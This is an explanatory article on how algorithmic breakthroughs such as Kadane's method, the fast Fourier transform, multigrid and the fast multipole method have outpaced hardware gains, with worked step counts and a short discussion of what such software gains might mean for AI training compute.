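# Software efficiency breakthroughs: how new algorithms have outpaced faster hardware, and what this suggests about AI

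## What a software step change is and how it is measured

The resources a computation needs depend on the machine that runs it and on the algorithm, the step-by-step method the program follows. Both have improved since the 1940s. Chips got faster fairly smoothly, while algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found this pattern in a survey of 113 families of algorithms, about half of which had hardly improved at all. A software step change is one of these jumps, a large drop in the resources a fixed task needs, caused by one change of method rather than many small refinements. This history interests AI forecasters because AI systems use enormous amounts of computing, and a step change could make them much cheaper without new chips.

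Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, gave the classic demonstration in *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a 1984 column in *Communications of the ACM* that became a chapter of his book *Programming Pearls*. He and a colleague, Eric Grosse, wrote the most obvious method for a small problem in carefully tuned FORTRAN and ran it on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Bentley then wrote the best method for the same problem in BASIC on a Radio Shack TRS-80, a home computer. For a list of n numbers, the Cray took 3.0 × n³ nanoseconds and the TRS-80 took 19.5 × n milliseconds.

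| Length of list (n) | Cray-1, obvious method | TRS-80, best method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 microseconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | 49 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 100,000 | 35 days | 32 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 95 years | 5.4 hours |

The longest times are calculated from the formulas rather than measured. Both machines need about fifty seconds for a list of about 2,500 numbers. On longer lists, the home computer finishes first, and its lead grows with the length of the list.

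### Counting steps

The task in Bentley's comparison is the maximum-subarray problem, which is to find the unbroken run of entries with the largest sum in a list that may include negative numbers. (If every entry is negative, the answer is the empty run, with sum zero.) Ulf Grenander of Brown University met the problem while looking for patterns in digitised pictures. His original problem concerned rectangles in a two-dimensional grid, but it took too long to solve, so he reduced it to a single row to understand it better.

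The list 4, −6, 5, −2, 7, −3 contains 21 different runs. The obvious method, brute force, adds up each run from scratch and keeps the largest total. For these six numbers, that takes 56 additions. The largest total is 10, from the run 5, −2, 7.

Much of that work is repetition. After adding 5 and −2, the program discards the total, then adds them again when it sums 5, −2 and 7. Grenander's improvement was to keep the total and add only the new entry, so each run takes one addition and the whole list takes 21.

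Jay Kadane, a statistician, heard the problem described at a Carnegie Mellon seminar and designed a better method within a minute. His program goes through the list once, from left to right, and keeps two numbers: the largest sum of any run ending at the current entry, and the largest sum found so far. At each entry, the program adds the entry to the first number. If the result is negative, the program resets it to zero, because a run with a negative total would only lower the sum of any run that continued from it.

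| Entry | Best sum ending here | Best sum so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −6 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −2 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| −3 | 7 | 10 |

Six steps give the same answer. The difference matters little for six numbers, but the three counts grow at very different rates. For a list of n numbers, brute force needs n(n+1)(n+2)/6 additions, or about n³/6 when n is large. Grenander's method needs about n²/2, and Kadane's needs n steps. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, a list of a million numbers takes a little over five years by brute force, about eight minutes by Grenander's method and one millisecond by Kadane's. Michael Shamos, working overnight, developed a method that came between Grenander's and Kadane's. It splits the list in half, solves each half in the same way and then checks the runs that cross the middle. This takes roughly n log n steps, or about 20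 milliseconds on the same machine.

The asymptotic cost of a method is how its number of steps grows with the problem size n. Computer scientists write it with a capital O, keeping only the fastest-growing term and dropping its multiplier, called the constant factor. Brute force is O(n³), or cubic, Grenander's method is O(n²), or quadratic, Shamos's is O(n log n), and Kadane's is O(n), or linear. The constant factor includes fractions like the one-sixth above and, when the cost is in seconds, the time one step takes on a particular machine. In the race between the Cray and the TRS-80, the Cray's constant factor was 6.5 million times smaller, which was enough for it to win on lists shorter than about 2,500 but not on longer ones.

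One can usually ignore constant factors, but not always. Sherry and Thompson used published pseudocode to count the actual steps of the first and latest algorithms in 65% of their families, and the gains were almost the same with constants as without them. One exception is matrix multiplication, where some of the asymptotically fastest methods have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. They also warn that complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have large constants, so the families they didn't count may have larger constants than this check suggests.

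Kadane's method takes about n steps, and no other method can take far fewer. A correct program has to look at every entry, since any entry it skipped might have changed the answer. A proven minimum like this is called a lower bound. Better code or a faster machine can still shorten each step, but no new algorithm will bring another gain as large as before.

Despite this gain, Grenander gave up that approach to pattern matching because his two-dimensional problem still required too much computation for him under every method then known. When Bentley wrote his column, he called the one-dimensional problem a toy, and none of the four programs had been used in a working system. Sherry and Thompson note that fast methods for the one-dimensional problem have since been used in genetics and other fields.

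### Separating software from hardware

The Cray and TRS-80 figures are a poor measure of the software's effect because the method, the programming language and the machine all changed at once. A fixed-hardware comparison runs the old and the new software on the same machine, so any difference comes from the software alone. Bentley made one of these as well, writing the four methods in C, timing them on a VAX-11/750 minicomputer and extrapolating to longer lists. For a million numbers, the cubic program would take 108,000 years, the quadratic one five months, Shamos's method 15 minutes and Kadane's 33 seconds.

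From first to last, that is a gain of about 100 billion times, but the TRS-80 beat the Cray by a factor of only about 150,000 because its program ran on a slower machine and in a slower language. Kadane's method ran about 590 times slower in BASIC on the TRS-80 than in C on the VAX, and brute force ran about 1,130 times faster in FORTRAN on the Cray than in C on the VAX. Dividing 100 billion by the product of those two factors, roughly 670,000, gives about 150,000.

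Running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so gains in the two multiply. A new algorithm lowers the number of steps. Better code for the same algorithm mostly shortens each step, for instance by reading memory in an order that suits the chip, or by translating the program into machine instructions in advance instead of interpreting it line by line. A faster machine also shortens each step. If a new algorithm needs a hundredth of the steps, better code makes each step ten times faster, and a new machine is five times faster, the total gain is 5,000. Bentley's handicap of 670,000 combines the effects of code and machine, because the TRS-80 and its BASIC interpreter were both slow, and his timings cannot show how much each contributed.

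Famous speed-up figures usually mislead by multiplying hardware and software gains into a single total. Bob Bixby reviewed how programs for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, improved from 1987 to 2002. In a passage that John D. Cook quotes on his blog, Bixby credits a factor of a thousand to machines and another thousand to algorithms, a millionfold in all, enough to cut a year's computation to under thirty seconds. Someone who hears only "a million times faster" will overestimate the software gain a thousandfold. The 43-million-fold speed-up that writers often quote for linear programming also combines hardware and software gains.

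Whether a software gain is large depends on how much users gained from faster hardware over the same years. The usual baseline is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If speed grows in proportion to transistor count, a software gain of G equals log₂ G doublings. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or about 20 years of hardware progress. In the step counts above, the drop from five years to a millisecond is a gain of about 170 billion, or 37 doublings, which would take hardware about 75 years.

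Processor speed does not follow transistor counts exactly, so Sherry and Thompson use measured performance as their baseline, taking the scores of processors from 1978 to 2017 on SPECInt, a standard set of test programs. But such a baseline is an average, and Bentley's timings show how much the speedup can vary between programs. On the VAX, a list of 100,000 numbers took 108 years by brute force and 3.3 seconds by Kadane's method. The second edition of *Programming Pearls*, published in 2000, gives 15 days and five milliseconds for the same size. Newer equipment (and probably better compilers) thus made the brute-force program about 2,600 times faster and Kadane's about 660 times faster, a difference of two doublings, even though both programs are short and solve the same problem. Converting a software gain into years of hardware progress therefore gives only a rough sense of scale.

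A figure for a software gain also has to specify the problem size, because the gain can change with it. On the VAX, Kadane's method is about 1,000 times faster than brute force on a list of a hundred numbers, and 100 billion times faster on a list of a million. A faster machine speeds up either method by roughly the same factor at every size, but the better algorithm makes that speedup more useful. With a machine ten times faster and the same amount of time, brute force can handle a list only 2.15 times as long, while Kadane's method can handle one ten times as long.

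A measure of speed-up also needs a starting point and an end point. For the maximum-subarray problem at n = 1 million, Sherry and Thompson report a gain of one million from the step from n³ to n², which they credit to Grenander. If the end point is Kadane's method instead, the gain is a trillion, again ignoring constants. Both figures are correct, which is a good reason to distrust any speed-up reported without its baseline.

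### The same measurements for AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. The program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Researchers count the operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a training run's total is its training compute. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days.

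Researchers compare training methods by how much compute each needs to reach a given score on a test, because training has no single correct answer like that of the maximum-subarray problem. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the training compute the old method would need to match its score, divided by the compute the new method uses. If the new method reaches a score with 10²⁴ FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10²⁴, the gain is 3. The measure counts operations rather than seconds, so it leaves out the speed of the chips, much as a fixed-hardware comparison does. It also leaves out improvements to code that get the same operations done in less time. As with Bentley's programs, the gain may be larger or smaller at another scale.

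The history of software can help to answer whether one change of method could cut the computation needed to train AI, or to run it once trained, by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A compute-equivalent gain of 1,000 would give everyone who already owns chips the benefit of about ten hardware doublings in the time it takes to adopt the new method. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on how much of the arithmetic in today's AI is avoidable, like the additions that brute force repeats.

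## Algorithms that change how cost grows with problem size

The maximum-subarray problem is a toy problem, but scientists and engineers have had similar gains in calculations they run every day. Three well-known cases are splitting a signal into its frequencies, finding an electric potential on a grid, and simulating bodies that all attract one another. In each case, somebody found a method whose number of steps grows much more slowly with problem size.

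### The fast Fourier transform

A digital recording of sound or ground movement is a list of readings taken at regular intervals. One can rebuild any such list by adding together waves of different frequencies, and the discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave to use. For n readings A(0), A(1), … A(n−1), the result for the wave that completes j cycles over the length of the list is

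X(j) = A(0) + A(1)·Wʲ + A(2)·W²ʲ + … + A(n−1)·W⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ʲ

Here W is the complex number e^(2πi/n). Multiplying a number by W rotates it by one nth of a circle, so multiplying n times returns it to its original value, and multiplying n/2 times reverses its sign. Each of the n frequencies needs a sum of n terms, so the direct method takes n² operations, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation.

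In 1965, James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM, and John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton and Bell Laboratories, showed how to do it in roughly n log n. The method that Cooley and Tukey published in *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series* is now called the fast Fourier transform, or FFT. Its simplest version separates the readings in even positions (0, 2, 4 and so on) from those in odd positions. Each half is a shorter list with its own Fourier transform. If E(j) is the transform of the even half and O(j) that of the odd half, then

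X(j) = E(j) + Wʲ·O(j)

This only rearranges the original sum. The saving comes from the fact that a list of n/2 readings has only n/2 different results, after which E and O repeat. Moving j forward by n/2 therefore leaves E and O as they were and turns Wʲ through half a circle, which gives

X(j + n/2) = E(j) − Wʲ·O(j)

One value of E and one of O supply two of the final results. The two half-length transforms take 2 × (n/2)² operations, or half of n², and combining them takes only n more. The program keeps splitting the halves in the same way until every list has one reading, which is its own transform.

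Three splits break the eight readings 9, 4, 3, 4, 9, 4, 3, 4 (positions 0 to 7) into single readings, and three rounds of combining put them back together.

| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 18, 0 (positions 0 and 4); 6, 0 (2 and 6); 8, 0 (1 and 5); 8, 0 (3 and 7) |
| Fours | 24, 0, 12, 0 (even positions); 16, 0, 0, 0 (odd positions) |
| All eight | 40, 0, 12, 0, 8, 0, 12, 0 |

The 40 in the last row is 24 + 16, and the 8 is 24 − 16. Dividing the last row by eight gives the signal's components: an average level of 5, a wave of height 3 that repeats every four readings, and a wave of height 1 that repeats every two. The first wave's 12 appears twice, at frequency 2 and at the mirror-image frequency 6, so its height is 24 ÷ 8.

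Each round produces eight numbers with one operation apiece, so the three rounds take 24 operations, against 64 for the direct method. For a list of n readings, where n is a power of two, there are log₂ n rounds of n operations, or n log₂ n in all. (Cooley and Tukey's own limit is twice that, because they also counted multiplications by one.)

The gain over the direct method is n² divided by n log₂ n, or n/log₂ n. For 1,024 readings, that is about 100. For 2²⁰ readings (a little over a million), it is about 52,000. Matching that gain through hardware would take nearly 16 doublings, or some 30 years of Moore's law.

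Cooley and Tukey timed an FFT program on an IBM 7094, a large computer of the period. It transformed 8,192 readings in about eight seconds. At the same time per operation, the direct method would have needed about 80 minutes. Janine Connes, one of the first people to bring Cooley a serious application, had interferometer records of about 512,000 readings each. At the 7094's speed, transforming one record would have taken more than seven months directly and about 12 minutes with the FFT, but the machine couldn't hold that much data. Norman Brenner, a graduate student at MIT, had to write a version that kept most of the data in slower storage.

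*The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Cooley, 1987) puts the speed-up for the Connes records at about 12,800, while the formula n/log₂ n gives about 27,000. The difference is roughly the factor of two between n log₂ n and the published limit, so even an inventor's figure depends on how one counts operations.

These gains are also measured against computing large transforms directly, which people mostly wouldn't have done. In 1953, Cooley had programmed an earlier method of Tukey's for estimating the frequencies in a signal, and its main attraction was that it avoided large Fourier transforms. For many users, the FFT made new calculations possible rather than reducing the computation they already did by a factor of 50,000.

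The even-odd split is one case of a more general rule. If n is the product of two whole numbers r and s, the work falls from n² to n(r + s), and r and s can be split further as long as they have factors. Powers of two are convenient for binary machines, although Cooley and Tukey found that powers of three need about 6% fewer operations by their count. A list of prime length can't be split this way, but the user can usually choose the length, and a suitable number is always within a few percent.

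Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version of the idea around 1805 but left it unpublished. Mathematicians found, published and used other versions over the next century and a half without attaching much importance to them, largely because the problems they worked on were small. For 12 readings, the rule above (with 3 and 4 as the factors) cuts 144 operations to 84, a useful but modest saving when working by hand. By the 1960s, electronic converters could take several hundred thousand readings a second, and for that many readings the same idea cut the number of operations by a factor of thousands.

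There was also a pressing need to detect Soviet nuclear tests with distant seismometers, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections and this was holding up a test ban. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, learned of the method from Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers and asked Cooley to program it. Garwin said that he wanted to study the spins in a crystal of helium-3, and Cooley found out only later that he was far more interested in detecting nuclear tests. Cooley did not see the significance and put his own research first, until Garwin's telephone calls, some of them to Cooley's manager, got him to write the program.

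The FFT was also more accurate. Lee Alsop, a geophysicist, tried it on 2,048 readings from an earthquake in the Rat Islands. He got the speed-up he expected, and further tests showed much smaller errors than with conventional methods. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, so less rounding error accumulates when there are fewer operations. Apart from rounding, the FFT gives the same answer as the direct sum, which made it easy to adopt.

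### Poisson's equation and multigrid

Roger Hockney, working independently of Cooley and Tukey, used a form of the FFT to solve Poisson's equation, one of the most common equations in physics. The equation relates an electric potential to the charges that produce it, and engineers also use it for problems in heat and fluid flow. It is written ∇²u = f, where u is the unknown potential, f depends on the known charges, and ∇²u measures how much the potential at a point differs from the average just around it.

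A computer solves the equation on a cubic grid with n points along each side, which gives n³ unknown values. Each value must equal the average of its six neighbours plus a known amount that depends on the charge at that point, so there is one equation for each unknown. When n is 64, there are 262,144 equations.

The best-known record of progress on this problem is a table in the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), edited by David Keyes. The first three columns below follow that table. The last two are calculated from the formulas, with base-2 logarithms and no constant factors.

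| Year and method | Numbers stored | Operations | Operations at n = 64 | Gain over previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947, banded elimination | n⁵ | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | |
| 1950, successive over-relaxation | n³ | n⁴ log n | 101 million | 44,000 |
| 1971, conjugate gradients | n³ | n³·⁵ log n | 12.6 million | 8 |
| 1984, full multigrid | n³ | n³ | 262,144 | 48 |

Elimination, the method taught in school for two equations in two unknowns, uses the first equation to remove an unknown from the others, then repeats with the next. If the program numbers the grid points row by row and layer by layer, a point's neighbours are at most n² places away in the list. Removing one unknown therefore changes about n² entries in each of about n² equations, which takes about n⁴ operations. Removing all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷ operations.

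The later methods start from a guess and improve it. In the simplest, called relaxation, the program goes through the grid and moves each value towards the value calculated from its neighbours. One pass, or sweep, takes about n³ operations, so the total work depends on the number of sweeps.

That number can be large because a sweep barely reduces some kinds of error, where the error is the difference between the current guess and the true answer. The known charge terms are the same in both, so they cancel, and each sweep averages the error at each point with its neighbours' errors. Suppose the points lie along a line and the new error at each point is half its old error plus half the average of its two neighbours' errors. If the errors alternate between 1 and −1, each point combines half of 1 with half of −1, and one sweep removes the error completely. If the error is a long, gentle wave,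 each point's neighbours have nearly the same error as the point itself, so averaging hardly changes it.

| Length of error wave, in grid spacings | Error left after one sweep | Sweeps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 8 | 85% | 15 |
| 32 | 99.0% | about 240 |
| 128 | 99.94% | about 3,800 |

An error with twice the wavelength takes about four times as many sweeps to remove. The longest waves are about as long as the grid, so the number of sweeps grows as n², and simple relaxation in three dimensions takes about n⁵ operations. Stopping early can also badly mislead a user, because the values look smooth and barely change between sweeps while a large long-wave error remains. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004) lists this as one way such solvers fail.

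Successive over-relaxation changes each value by more than the amount that would make it agree with its neighbours. With the right amount of overshoot, the number of sweeps grows as n log n instead of n² log n, where the logarithm accounts for the greater accuracy needed on a finer grid. The conjugate gradient method adjusts all the values together at each step, in a direction chosen to avoid undoing earlier progress. On its own, it does little better than well-tuned over-relaxation on this problem. To reduce the total work to n³·⁵ log n, it needs a preconditioner, a quick approximate solution applied at every step.

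Multigrid deals with long waves by changing the grid. A wave 128 spacings long on the original grid is only 64 spacings long on a grid that keeps every second point, and four spacings long after five such coarsenings. There, a sweep halves it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Make a few sweeps on the fine grid, which removes the short-wave error and leaves a smooth one.
2. Calculate by how much each equation is still wrong. The remaining error obeys another Poisson equation, with these amounts in place of the charges.
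3. Pass that equation to a grid with half as many points per side. A smooth error loses little there, because a few points are enough to describe it.
4. Treat the coarser grid in the same way, and continue down to a grid so small that elimination solves it at once.
5. Work back up, filling in the correction between the coarse points, adding it to the finer grid's values, and making a few more sweeps to remove the roughness this introduces.

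The coarse grids add little work. Each has an eighth as many points as the next finer one, so a sweep on every grid takes 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7 as much work as a sweep on the finest alone. Full multigrid also gets its first guess with little computation, by solving the problem on the coarsest grid and using each solution as the starting point for the next finer one. This leaves only a small error to remove at each level, so a fixed number of cycles is enough for any n. The total work is proportional to n³, which matches the lower bound, because writing down n³ answers takes n³ steps.

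Reducing the work from n⁷ to n³ gives a gain of 64⁴ at n = 64, which is about 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. The U.S. Department of Energy's contributors called the gain "more than a million" and comparable to what Moore's law had provided over the same period. They assumed that hardware doubled every 18 months, so 24 doublings would take 36 years, close to the 37 years from 1947 to 1984. If hardware had doubled every two years instead, it would have gained only about 370,000-fold, well behind the algorithms.

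The factor of 16.8 million is the product of three improvements. Over-relaxation contributed most of it, a factor of 44,000, while multigrid contributed a factor of 48. Multigrid's factor grows slowly with the size of the grid, reaching about 320 at n = 1,024.

Banded elimination is also a baseline that favors multigrid. At n = 64 it has to store about a billion numbers, far more than any machine of 1947 could hold, so nobody was then running the calculation that multigrid is supposed to have shortened by a factor of 16.8 million. Simple relaxation, which mathematicians already knew in the nineteenth century, stores only n³ numbers. With the same logarithm as in the table, it takes n⁵ log n operations, so multigrid's gain over it at n = 64 is about 25,000. That is still between 14 and 15 doublings, but nearly 700 times smaller than 16.8 million.

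Constant factors lower the speedup further. Multigrid does several sweeps per grid and several operations per point in each sweep. If that comes to 50 operations per unknown, and elimination's constant is close to one, a speedup of 16.8 million becomes about 340,000.

The report, to which more than 300 scientists contributed, was a request for funding. Its opening summary asks for "major new investment" in simulation, including research on algorithms. The U.S. Department of Energy's existing programme cost about $57 million a year, and the contributors said the field could make good use of up to ten times as much. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that reports like this one may pick fast-improving algorithms to make their point. The formulas are sound, but Poisson's equation on an even, cubic grid is close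 to the best case for a fast solver, so progress on it is poor evidence of how much a typical computation gained.

The 2004 volume calls multigrid and Fourier-based solvers "more fragile" than general-purpose ones, and they can perform much worse outside that best case. For example, if heat flows much more easily in one direction than another, the usual sweeps no longer smooth the error in every direction, and a standard multigrid program may converge slowly or fail. Elimination is slower but depends far less on such details.

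### Gravity among many bodies

Gravity obeys Poisson's equation too, with mass in place of charge. But when the mass is in clumps, as it is in a galaxy, a regular grid wastes most of its points on empty space, so astronomers often track the bodies themselves. At each step, the program adds up the pull on every body from all the others, then moves the bodies a short way. For n bodies, each step requires computing about n² forces, or a trillion for a million bodies, and a simulation may need thousands of steps.

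Much of that effort goes into detail that makes almost no difference. A distant cluster of stars pulls almost exactly as a single star of the same total mass would if placed at the cluster's centre of mass. Suppose two stars of mass 1 are two units apart, and a third body lies on the line through them, ten units from their midpoint. In units where the pull is mass divided by distance squared, the two exact forces are 1/81 and 1/121, which add up to 0.02061. A single star of mass 2 at the midpoint gives 2/100, or 0.02, an error of 3%. At twice the distance the error is 0.75%. The percentage error falls with the square of the distance because the largest errors from the nearer and farther stars cancel when the combined star is placed at their centre of mass.

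Andrew Appel published a hierarchical method based on this idea in 1985. The best-known version came a year later from the astrophysicists Barnes and Hut (1986), in *A hierarchical O(N log N) force-calculation algorithm*. They claimed that it was simpler than earlier hierarchical programs and made a rigorous error analysis possible.

Barnes and Hut's program puts all the bodies in one large cube, divides it into eight smaller cubes, and keeps dividing any cube that holds more than one body. For every cube, or cell, it records the total mass and the centre of mass. To find the force on a body, it starts with the largest cell and divides the cell's width by its distance from the body. If the ratio is below a chosen threshold, θ, called the opening angle, the program treats the cell as a single mass. Otherwise it tests the eight smaller cells inside. The UW Interactive Data Lab's *The Barnes-Hut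 Approximation* lets readers try different values of θ on a two-dimensional version and watch the number of calculations change.

With θ = 0.5, a cell 10 units wide and 25 units away has a width-to-distance ratio of 0.4, so the program uses the cell whole. At 15 units away, the ratio is 0.67, so the program uses the smaller cells inside it instead.

This takes n log n steps because each size of cell adds about the same amount of work. The program uses a cell whole only if it is far enough away and the cell containing it, which is twice as wide, is too close to be used whole. The cells of any one size that meet both conditions lie in a shell around the body. Doubling the cell size also doubles the shell's inner and outer radii, so the shell holds the same number of cells, about 29/θ³ by a rough calculation for evenly spread bodies. The number of cell sizes grows as log n, and the program repeats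 this work for each of the n bodies.

A million bodies need between six and seven sizes of cell. With θ = 1, each body takes part in about 200 calculations instead of a million, a gain of about 5,000. With θ = 0.5, it takes part in about 1,600, a gain of about 600. Halving the opening angle makes the program eight times slower, so the speed-up depends as much on the accuracy the user wants as on the number of bodies. Astronomers also needed to understand the error before they would trust the method. Barnes and Hut (1989), in *Error analysis of a tree code*, wrote that such programs had only just begun to catch on in stellar dynamics because the approximations were new and unfamiliar. They found that theory could account well for the error from replacing one distant cell with a point, but that it was harder to predict how many such errors together affect the total force on a body.

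Reaching high accuracy takes less computation if each group is described in more detail than if the opening angle is made smaller. The centre of mass is the start of a series called a multipole expansion, whose later terms describe how stretched the group is and then finer features of its shape. For the two stars, the next term raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.0206 and cuts the error from 3% to 0.05%.

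Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin of Yale built a faster method on these expansions, the fast multipole method. The mathematics is simplest for a world of two dimensions. If a complex number z gives the position of a point relative to the centre of a group, the potential there is

M·log z + a₁/z + a₂/z² + a₃/z³ + …

M is the group's total mass, and each a is a sum over its bodies, so the program calculates it once and can use it for any distant point. (To get aₖ, multiply each mass by the kth power of its position, add up the results and divide by −k.)

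Someone who stops after p terms can calculate a limit on the error in advance. If the point is at least twice as far from the centre as any body in the group, the error is at most M/2ᵖ. Twenty terms bring it below a millionth of M, and 40 below a trillionth. According to Reif and Tate (1996), the number of terms needed is the logarithm of the total mass or charge divided by the permitted error, so each further digit of accuracy takes only three or four more terms. Reducing the error from one cell by a digit using a smaller opening angle θ alone means dividing θ by about three, which makes the program roughly 30 times slower.

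Expansions alone would still leave n log n steps, since the program would have to add the pull of groups of every size for each body. Greengard and Rokhlin removed the logarithm by calculating the pull of groups on whole groups instead of on single bodies. Their program divides space into boxes, as Barnes and Hut did, until each of the smallest holds only a few bodies. It calculates an expansion for each small box and combines these into expansions for the larger boxes. Then it works back down from the larger boxes to the smaller ones. For each box, it converts the expansions of distant boxes into a single series that describes their joint pull anywhere inside the box, and uses that series as the starting point for the smaller boxes within. For each smaller box, it only has to add the pull of boxes that were too close to include in the larger box's series, and the number of these has a fixed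 limit. Finally, it uses the series for each of the smallest boxes to calculate the pull on each body inside, and adds the pull of the body's immediate neighbours directly.

The number of boxes is proportional to the number of bodies, n, and the work per box doesn't depend on n, so the total work is O(n). *A Fast Algorithm for Particle Simulations* (Greengard and Rokhlin, 1987) showed that this method can keep its error no larger than the computer's own rounding error, so users can get the same accuracy as they would from all-pairs summation.

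The drawback of the fast multipole method is its large constant factor. Greengard and Rokhlin (1988) explain in *On the Efficient Implementation of the Fast Multipole Algorithm* that this factor depends on how much computation it takes to move an expansion from one box to another. In two dimensions, the work grows as p², where p is the number of terms, so 20 terms take about 400 multiplications. In three dimensions, it grows faster. In 2004, the U.S. Department of Energy's contributors gave the large constant and a lack of free software as the two reasons the method had spread slowly in the nearly two decades since its invention.

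### Where the simple method still wins

All of these gains come from avoiding work that the simple method did not need to do. Direct Fourier summation repeats the same partial sums for one frequency after another, much as brute force repeats additions in the maximum-subarray problem. The FFT computes each sum once and gets the same answer.

Multigrid, Barnes-Hut and the fast multipole method also reuse partial results, but most of their saving comes from allowing an error whose size the user controls. All three work because the influence of a distant charge or mass varies smoothly from place to place, so a few numbers can describe it. For Poisson's equation, this error need not reduce useful accuracy, because the grid is itself an approximation, and solving its equations more accurately than they represent the real potential brings no benefit. Some problems have neither repeated work nor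 detail that can safely be ignored, so they allow no similar gain.

Where such a gain exists, it applies only above a certain problem size, called the crossover size. Suppose a simple method takes n² steps and a better one takes 100 × n log₂ n, where 100 is the constant factor. The two take the same number of steps when n = 100 × log₂ n, so the crossover size is 996. In the race between the Cray and the TRS-80, it was about 2,500.

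| Problem size (n) | Simple method, n² | Better method, 100 × n log₂ n | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 66,000 | Simple, by 6.6 times |
| 996 | 992,000 | 992,000 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 13 million | Better, by 7.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 2 billion | Better, by 500 times |

The crossover rises slightly faster than the constant. It would be at about 59 with a constant factor of 10, and at about 13,700 with a factor of 1,000. The rough count for Barnes-Hut gives a crossover with all-pairs summation at about 60 bodies when θ = 1 and about 750 when θ = 0.5. The work of building and searching the cells would raise both figures.

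On a real machine, the crossover can come at a much larger problem size than the formulas suggest. Swatski, Khuvis and Gobbert (2014) solved Poisson's equation in two dimensions in Matlab and Octave, two programs for numerical work. They compared elimination with three classical iterative methods and with conjugate gradients. Although the work elimination requires grows faster, it was the fastest method at every size until it ran out of memory. They didn't test multigrid. Matlab's elimination is also much better than the 1947 version, because it is highly refined and skips most of the zeros in the equations.

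Good programs therefore use both kinds of method. A multigrid solver uses elimination on its coarsest grid, and a fast multipole program sums nearby pairs directly. Programmers often stop an FFT's splitting early and transform the short lists with code written for that length.

As hardware gets faster, people take on larger problems, and more of those problems pass the crossover size above which the algorithm that scales better is faster. People used the first electronic computers for much larger problems than before, which the slow methods took too long to solve. Cooley recounts that in 1952 someone had asked a professor of numerical analysis why anyone should still look for faster algorithms when the new computers were so quick. Fifty years later, when computers could do a trillion operations a second, the U.S. Department of Energy's contributors saw new interest in the fast multipole method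 and other fast solvers whose constant factors had put people off.

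## Solvers that exploit the structure of real problems

A formula gives the speedup from the FFT or multigrid at any problem size, but many planning and logic problems have no such formula. Programs for these problems, called solvers, have become thousands of times faster on many of the instances (concrete cases, such as one airline's crew schedule) that companies and engineers need to solve. Other instances of similar size still can't be solved in practice. Researchers can measure the speedup only by running old and new solvers on a collection of instances, so the result depends heavily on which instances they choose.

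### Linear programming

Suppose a factory makes two products. A batch of the first earns $5,000 and needs three machine-hours and one tonne of material. A batch of the second earns $4,000 and needs two machine-hours and two tonnes. The factory has 12 machine-hours and six tonnes a day. If it makes x batches of the first product and y of the second, its profit in thousands of dollars is 5x + 4y, and it wants to make this as large as possible subject to

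3x + 2y ≤ 12 (machine-hours)

x + 2y ≤ 6 (tonnes)

with neither x nor y below zero. This is a linear program, and the limits are its constraints. On a graph, the plans that satisfy every constraint fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). The corners earn 0, 20, 21 and 12. In a linear program like this one, some corner is always at least as good as any other plan, so the factory should make 3 batches of the first product and 1.5 of the second.

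The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, repeatedly moves to a neighbouring corner that earns more. Here it could go from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and then to (3, 1.5), where it stops because both neighbours earn less. Checking every corner would be impractical in a large model. With 100 variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰. The simplex method usually visits very few of them, but mathematicians have constructed problems on which common versions of it visit exponentially many.

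In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan found a method with a much better guarantee. Even in the worst case, its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. It had little practical use, and programmers soon dropped it. According to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), the general feeling in the mid-1980s was that the simplex method would not get much faster. Over the next two decades, simplex programs sped up enormously because programmers learned to use features that real models tend to share, though the method's guarantee was no better than before.

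One such feature is that most constraints involve only a few variables. A late-1980s airline model for assigning aircraft to flights had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. That makes 29.7 million possible coefficients, but only 101,377 of them, or 0.3%, are nonzero. A solver that stores and multiplies only these avoids nearly all the arithmetic, as long as its intermediate steps don't replace the zeros with other numbers.

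Real models also contain many parts that a solver can remove before it starts solving, in a step called presolve. If the factory's planner had added the constraint x + y ≤ 10, the solver could drop it, because the other constraints already keep x at 4 or less and y at 3 or less. Each removal may make others possible.

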